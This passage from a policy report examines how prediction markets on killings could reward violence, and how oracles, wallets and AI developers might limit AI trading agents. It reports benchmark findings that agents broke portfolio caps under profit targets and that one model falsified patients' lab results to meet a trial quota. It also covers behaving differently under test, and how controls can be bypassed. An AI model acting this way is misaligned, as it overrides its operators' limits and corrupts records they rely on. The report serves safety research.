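An oracle can block a payout even if nobody can change the smart contract. On Polymarket's offshore venue, voters in the UMA oracle can choose "yes", "no" or, if neither fits, an even split that pays $0.50 per share.

An even split, which pays $0.50 per share, is a poor way to void a market on a killing. A trader who bought 100,000 "yes" shares at $0.02 would receive $50,000 for a $2,000 stake. To remove the profit, the oracle would have to report the earlier price, so that each "yes" share paid $0.02 and each "no" share paid $0.98. Designers would have to build this option into the smart contract from the start. This seems feasible, since Polymarket already uses a special settlement contract for sport, examined in ChainSecurity's *Polymarket UMASportsOracle Audit* (2025), and could build another for markets on political leaders.

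The voters could also answer "no" to a contract on a murder that did happen. The killer would then get no money, but people who bet "no" would be paid because of a false answer, and traders would have less reason to trust the oracle in any other market. If voters can void a market, those who hold the losing side would also be tempted to void it to save their own bets.

### Who can act when the contract can't be changed?

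A permissionless market has several layers, and different people control them.

| Layer | Who can act | What they can do | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | The company or group that runs it | Hide a contract, or block countries and wallets | Trading directly with the smart contract |
| Smart contract | Nobody, unless its designers built in a control | Apply any cap, pause or delay written into the code | Creating another contract without those controls |
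| Oracle | Token holders or appointed reporters | Answer "no" or void the market | Selling the shares before the oracle answers |
| Stablecoin issuer | The company behind the token | Freeze tokens at a chosen address | Betting in a currency that has no issuer |

The website is the easiest layer to control, and on some venues controlling it is quite effective. Polymarket halted trading on its offshore venue on 29 October 2026 after a security incident at an outside provider, as reported in ABC News' *Polymarket paused international trading after security issue* (2026). It could do this because it matches buy and sell orders itself and uses the blockchain only to settle them. Governments can also act on this layer, as South Korea did when it blocked access to Polymarket in August, according to Dawson's *Polymarket blocked in South Korea for facilitating illegal gambling* (2026). Closing the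 website achieves much less where smart contracts also match the orders.

The stablecoin issuer can act last, even after the oracle has reported "yes", but both of its options have drawbacks. If it freezes the address that holds the stakes, it also locks up everyone else's bets, and some venues keep the stakes for many markets at one address. If it waits and freezes only the killer's address, it has to identify the killer among the winners before the killer exchanges the tokens for something else. A delay written into the smart contract would give the issuer and the police more time.

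### Do strict rules push bets elsewhere?

Platforms often object that if they refuse a contract, people will place the same bet somewhere with no rules. The Vance contract shows that bettors readily switch to another contract on the same venue, but there is much less evidence on whether they switch venues. No published study seems to have followed traders after a ban or a new carve-out.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Betting on geopolitics reached a record in the first days of the Iran war, when Polymarket offered war contracts that most of its rivals refused to list. This fits the objection, but a war would have increased such betting anyway. Some people will also evade restrictions to bet, as Americans did when they got around the ban on Polymarket's offshore venue. But Augur's death contracts attracted little money in 2018, though today's venues are much easier to use.

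Closing a market could increase the incentive to kill even if only a little of the betting moves to an anonymous venue. Suppose a registered exchange closes a $10 million market on a leader's departure, and a tenth of the money moves to an anonymous venue that had no such market before. Total betting falls by 90%, but a killer who needs anonymity can now win up to $1 million instead of nothing. If the anonymous venue already had the same contract, closing the larger market probably reduces what the killer can win, because traders link the two markets.

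The objection is therefore weak for wars and famous leaders, because offshore contracts on them already exist. It would be stronger for less prominent people, but registered exchanges don't list contracts on killing them, so there are few bets to displace. The objection is also stronger against bans than against carve-outs. If an exchange excludes deaths, people can still bet on a resignation there, so they have little reason to move to an exchange that doesn't.

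## What can wallet makers and AI developers do?

Wallet makers can block an agent's bet before it reaches any market, and AI developers can make the agent less likely to attempt it. This matters because a platform can refuse only the orders it receives, and a permissionless market may have no one who can refuse orders.

### Following a bet through a wallet's rules

Suppose an operator gives an agent $5,000 and tells it to make money on prediction markets. The operator copies the spending caps from an example in Circle's documentation: $100 per payment, $500 a day, $2,000 a week and $5,000 a month. On a permissionless market, the agent finds a contract on whether someone will kill a named judge this month and tries to buy 5,000 "yes" shares at $0.02 each.

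The caps allow this bet because it costs exactly $100, but it would pay $5,000 if somebody killed the judge. If there were enough sellers, the agent could spend its monthly allowance on 250,000 shares at that price. A spending cap limits only what the operator can lose. A cap on the payout would shrink this bet, but it would hardly affect an agent that bets $98 that a politician will survive in order to collect $100.

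| Rule | What happens to the $100 bet | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Allowed | Any small bet at long odds |
| List of permitted smart contracts | Blocked, unless the operator has approved this market | Harmful-event contracts on an approved market |
| List of permitted event contracts | Blocked | A contract that a killing would trigger but that doesn't mention one |
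| One-day delay on payments to a new address | Held, so the operator can cancel it | Later bets on the same market |
| A person's signature above $1,000 | Allowed | Any number of smaller bets, up to the caps |
| A person's signature for each new event contract | Held until the person decides | Bets that the person approves without reading |
| Revocable key | Allowed, but the operator can prevent the next bet | Payments the agent has already made |

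A list of permitted smart contracts works well for an agent that needs only a few venues, unless one smart contract handles all of a market's questions. An operator who approves that smart contract for questions about elections also approves it for questions about killings. *CDP Wallet Policies* (Starr, Dalal and Jayakumaran, 2025) says Coinbase's wallets can also check the details of what an agent asks a smart contract to do, so a rule could allow some event contracts and block others. Somebody would still have to read the questions and decide which contracts to allow. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends putting hard limits as close to the wallet as possible, but expects that deciding whether a counterparty is appropriate, and not merely allowed, will often happen elsewhere.

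The rules also have to cover signed messages. On Polymarket's offshore venue, a bet starts as a signed order, not a blockchain transaction, so a wallet that checks only transactions could miss it. Coinbase's rules cover both.

A trading agent rarely needs to create smart contracts, so its wallet should block that by default. This would stop the agent in Marino and Juels's scenario from setting up its bounty, which would stay open even if the agent's key were later revoked.

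### Who can change the rules?

Rules do little good if the agent can change them. Rodrigo Coelho, who runs the crypto company Edge & Node, told Mavrou that keeping a spending limit in the agent's own software is unwise, because the bug that causes the overspending may also break the budget counter. Coinbase instead enforces its rules in the sealed hardware that signs payments. Circle emails the operator a code before it changes a rule, but this offers little protection if the agent can read that mailbox. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, requires biometric confirmation to raise a spending limit.

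An operator can also write rules that permit more than intended. In an example from Starr and colleagues, one rule allows any payment of up to 1 ether, and another allows up to 2 ether if the recipient is on an approved list. The list doesn't restrict payments below 1 ether, so the rules would allow a $100 bet on a death.

### When should a person approve a payment?

Some wallets let an agent act alone within narrow limits and require signatures from people for anything larger. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes this arrangement for Safe, a widely used smart-contract wallet. Size limits can miss bets on harmful events, because those bets can be small. AESP would check each payment against eight rules, including a review of first payments, and send any that failed to the operator's device. Documentation from Cobo, another wallet company, also distinguishes conditions that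 block a payment from those that trigger a review. A wallet could use a review condition to ask about each new event contract and show the contract's question in plain words.

People stop reading approval requests if they get too many. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to confirm everything. One of the models that traded on Kalshi in early 2026 made 886 trades in eight weeks, or about 16 a day. An operator who had to approve each trade would probably soon approve them out of habit. Asking once per event contract would produce far fewer requests.

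### How well do wallet guards work?

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) compared several guards on a simulated blockchain. In 140 scenarios, a misled agent proposed a transaction that would lose its owner's money or property, and in 120 others the transaction was honest. A fixed list of permitted contracts, actions and recipients prevented 71.4% of the harmful outcomes but blocked one honest transaction in six. A guard that simulated each transaction before signing prevented 57.9%, and it missed every attack in which conditions changed between the check and the payment.

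Ghosh's own system prevented 93.6% of attacks and let through 97.5% of legitimate transactions. Before each transaction, it calculates the range the wallet's balances should end up in, and the wallet cancels the whole transaction if they fall outside it. In all nine failures, the agent made a series of small trades that each lost an amount the rules allowed, and only a total budget of $5,000 limited the combined loss.

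Ghosh designed both the system and the attacks, so these rates don't predict performance against real thieves. The tests measured harm to the wallet's owner. An agent that pays a fair price for a bet on a death loses nothing on average, so the bet is harmless by this measure. Ghosh's system might still block the bet because it rejects tokens whose price it doesn't track, but it would block a bet on the weather for the same reason.

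A language model that reviews each payment could at least read the event contract's question. In a smaller set of Ghosh's scenarios, such a reviewer prevented 58.3% of the attacks. Showing it a simulation of the payment helped with some attacks but made it approve others more often, because the simulation showed nothing suspicious. Ghosh didn't test the reviewer on event contracts, where the warning sign may be much easier to spot.

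### What do developers forbid?

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid using their models to facilitate violence, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also bans intimidation. These rules clearly apply to an agent that offers a bounty or threatens a journalist over a missile report.

It is less clear how AI developers' usage policies apply to a bet. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review personalised recommendations to buy or sell investment products, including digital assets, before anyone acts on them. The policy doesn't specify whether event contracts count as investment products. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* bars unauthorised, illegal or fraudulent financial transactions but doesn't mention event contracts. Where the bet is legal, an agent that stakes $98 on a politician's survival probably breaks none of these rules. Developers could close this gap by adding one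 sentence that forbids agents to take either side of a harmful-event contract.

OpenAI also wants an agent and its user to agree on a "scope of autonomy" that sets what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must ask. Every scope has a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope. The agent may not deceive people, acquire resources or create further agents unless the user or developer authorises it. For the operator with $5,000, the scope might allow contracts on elections and interest rates, limit losses to $500, exclude any contract that pays if people are harmed, and expire after 30 days. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

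### Do agents keep to their limits?

Three recent tests measured whether agents respect a limit when breaking it would help them reach a goal. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) gave eight models 828 economic decisions, such as managing a portfolio with a cap on risky holdings. It varied whether the pressure to break a rule came from the user, from someone else or only from the agent's own target. A longer version raised the target every ten rounds.

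*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on tasks in which the rules they had been given made the goal harder to reach. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but could find only 30. One model changed the lab results of the other 25 patients in the database so that they would qualify.

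*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had models drive tractors in a farming game. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took 2 units of fuel out of about 200. In half the games, morality was one of the factors in the score.

| Test | Condition | How often agents broke the limit or killed the animal |
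|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, portfolio cap | A user asks the agent to exceed the cap | 0% in all eight models |
| Ling and colleagues, portfolio cap | Nobody asks, but the agent has a target return | 92% and 94% in two models, over 30% in two more |
| Ling and colleagues, rising target | The agent can meet the target within the cap | 0% |
| Ling and colleagues, rising target | The agent can't meet the target within the cap | 87.5% on average at first |
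| Li and colleagues | The rules conflict with a performance target | 0% to 62.8%, depending on the model |
| Brazilek and colleagues | Morality counts towards the score | Under 6% in five of six reasoning models |
| Brazilek and colleagues | The instructions don't mention morality | Over 84% in all six |

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't ensure that it will avoid the same harm when nobody requests it. An agent that would refuse a request to bet on a murder might still place the bet when told only to make money.

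An impossible target seems particularly dangerous. Seven of the eight models kept to the cap when a permitted trade could reach the target, but broke it at least 90% of the time once none could. All six models that traded real money on Kalshi lost some of it, so even a modest profit target may be impossible to meet honestly. It would be safer to tell the agent to stop and report when it falls behind. But in a similar test, where meeting the target required paying less than the minimum wage, three of the eight models never did so.

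Stating a limit helps, but other instructions can weaken its effect. When Brazilek and colleagues added four lines on how the tractor worked, the share of animals killed rose from 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. Running over a pig in a simple game is very different from helping to kill a person, and models may be less careful to avoid harm in a game. But a trading agent's instructions will also contain many lines about fees and order types, which could weaken the effect of a single line about violence.

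Li and colleagues found that models often judged their own behaviour unethical afterwards, so failure to recognise a problem doesn't fully explain why they broke the rules. Compared with earlier versions, newer models broke the rules more often in four model families and less often in five. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result, with no violations in 80 runs, which suggests that training can make a large difference, although few of the scenarios involved finance.

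### What can monitoring detect?

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can check the agent's messages and reasoning, whereas a venue receives only an order. Anthropic monitors use of its models and can suspend accounts. OpenAI uses automated monitoring and, after human review, may refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police.

A developer could also count how many agents running on its models are betting on the same person's survival, which no single operator can do. The count would miss agents that run on other companies' models, so developers would have to share their counts to estimate the total.

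Ling and colleagues warn that monitoring for a gradual rise in violations would catch most of these failures too late, because behaviour changed abruptly. Checking every attempted trade would be better for harmful-event contracts.

### Marino and Juels's research programme

Marino and Juels want researchers to test agents before anyone gives them access to cryptocurrency. The tests would cover whether an agent creates fraudulent smart contracts, hides its transactions or buys things on the dark web. They also want researchers to test agents that nobody plans to give access, because an agent might learn to use a blockchain by itself.

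Their other proposals concern blockchains and payments. Agents could have spending limits, wallets that need a second signature from a person or a more trusted agent, reversible payments, and kill switches for the smart contracts they create. Wallet companies and exchanges could watch known agent accounts and look for signs of agents elsewhere. Stablecoin issuers and other platforms that control funds could require proof of human approval for unusual payments. Marino and Juels want research on how an agent might trick a person into giving that approval.

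Companies already offer spending limits, lists of permitted recipients and second signatures, though mostly to protect the owner's money. Reversible payments and kill switches are harder to introduce, because many people use blockchains so that nobody can undo a payment. Marino and Juels accept that the blockchain community would probably reject excessive controls, and suggest carefully limiting the controls to agents.

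Marino and Juels call the first tests of whether agents exploit flawed smart contracts or fall for blockchain fraud "promising, if incomplete". Work by Ling, Li and Brazilek and their colleagues adds evidence on how agents behave under pressure. But none of this research tests an agent that has both a crypto wallet and access to a prediction market on someone's death.

### A test with harmful-event contracts

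Developers could test whether an agent avoids harmful contracts by giving it $10,000 in simulated money, a goal of making a profit, and 200 event contracts, ten of them on killings or attacks involving fictional people. Each harmful contract would be paired with a harmless one that has the same price, market depth and true probability. For example, one contract might pay if someone kills a minister, and the other if the minister resigns. If the agent traded the resignation contract in 40% of runs and the killing contract in 10%, the gap would show that it was avoiding the harm and not just unlikely events.

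The researchers would record three kinds of behaviour separately:

- **Trading.** Does the agent buy either side of a harmful-event contract?
- **Supplying depth.** How much could someone who bets on the killing win from the agent's "no" shares and open offers? If 30% of 10,000 agents each staked $98 on "no", the total would be $294,000.
- **Acting on the outcome.** Does the agent try to cause the event or change how the contract settles? In some runs it could come across a warning of an attack, and in others it could email the journalist whose report will decide the market.

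Arora and Malpani have already built part of what such a test needs. Their simulator replays real Kalshi order books, and an agent can accept offers or post its own. But a replay can't show whether an agent would try to change the outcome, because the events have already happened. Testing that requires a simulated world in which prices and events respond to the agent's actions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites a precedent for this behaviour, an experiment in which an agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark.

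The researchers could then vary the instructions. Some agents would receive only the profit goal, some would also be told not to profit from harm, and some would have a target they couldn't meet honestly. Other runs should put many agents in the same market, since Vaid found that cheating spreads between agents.

Testing for rare behaviour takes a very large number of runs. If an agent never threatens the journalist in 300 runs, the researchers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. They would need about 30,000 runs without a threat to lower that limit to 1 in 10,000.

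### Would the agent know it was a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that a high-stakes task can make a model suspicious, because people probably don't yet use models for such tasks. The trading part of the proposed test should seem fairly ordinary, since real venues have listed contracts on war and on leaders leaving office. An email address for the one journalist who decides a market would look more contrived. Brazilek and colleagues left animal deaths out of the stated scoring so that models would be less likely to guess what the game measured, and a market test could do the same.

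Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether models recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs so often stated that it was being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes training by OpenAI that reduced covert misbehaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising tests. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not their outputs state that they are being tested.

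Lynch and colleagues found a large difference in their blackmail experiments, so the effect probably varies by model and task. Researchers could report separate results for runs in which the agent mentions a test, although this would miss agents that recognise a test without saying so. OpenAI tells its models to act as if the consequences are real even when they are probably in a simulation.

### Operators who remove the controls

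Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Its developer then can't monitor it or suspend the user, and nobody can withdraw the model once people have copied it. Open-weight models don't necessarily start out worse. In the tests by Li and colleagues, they broke the rules in 16% to 44% of runs, compared with 0% to 63% for models that only companies can run.

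Most wallet rules protect an operator from an agent, so the operator can usually switch them off. A company that signs payments could make some rules compulsory, as Coinbase does when it blocks payments it rates as high-risk. These rules could also block purchases of contracts on harmful events. An operator who objected could move the money to a wallet whose key no company holds.

These controls therefore won't stop a determined operator from betting on a killing. But the operator can win only what others bet on the target's survival, and controls on ordinary trading agents could keep much of that money out of the market.
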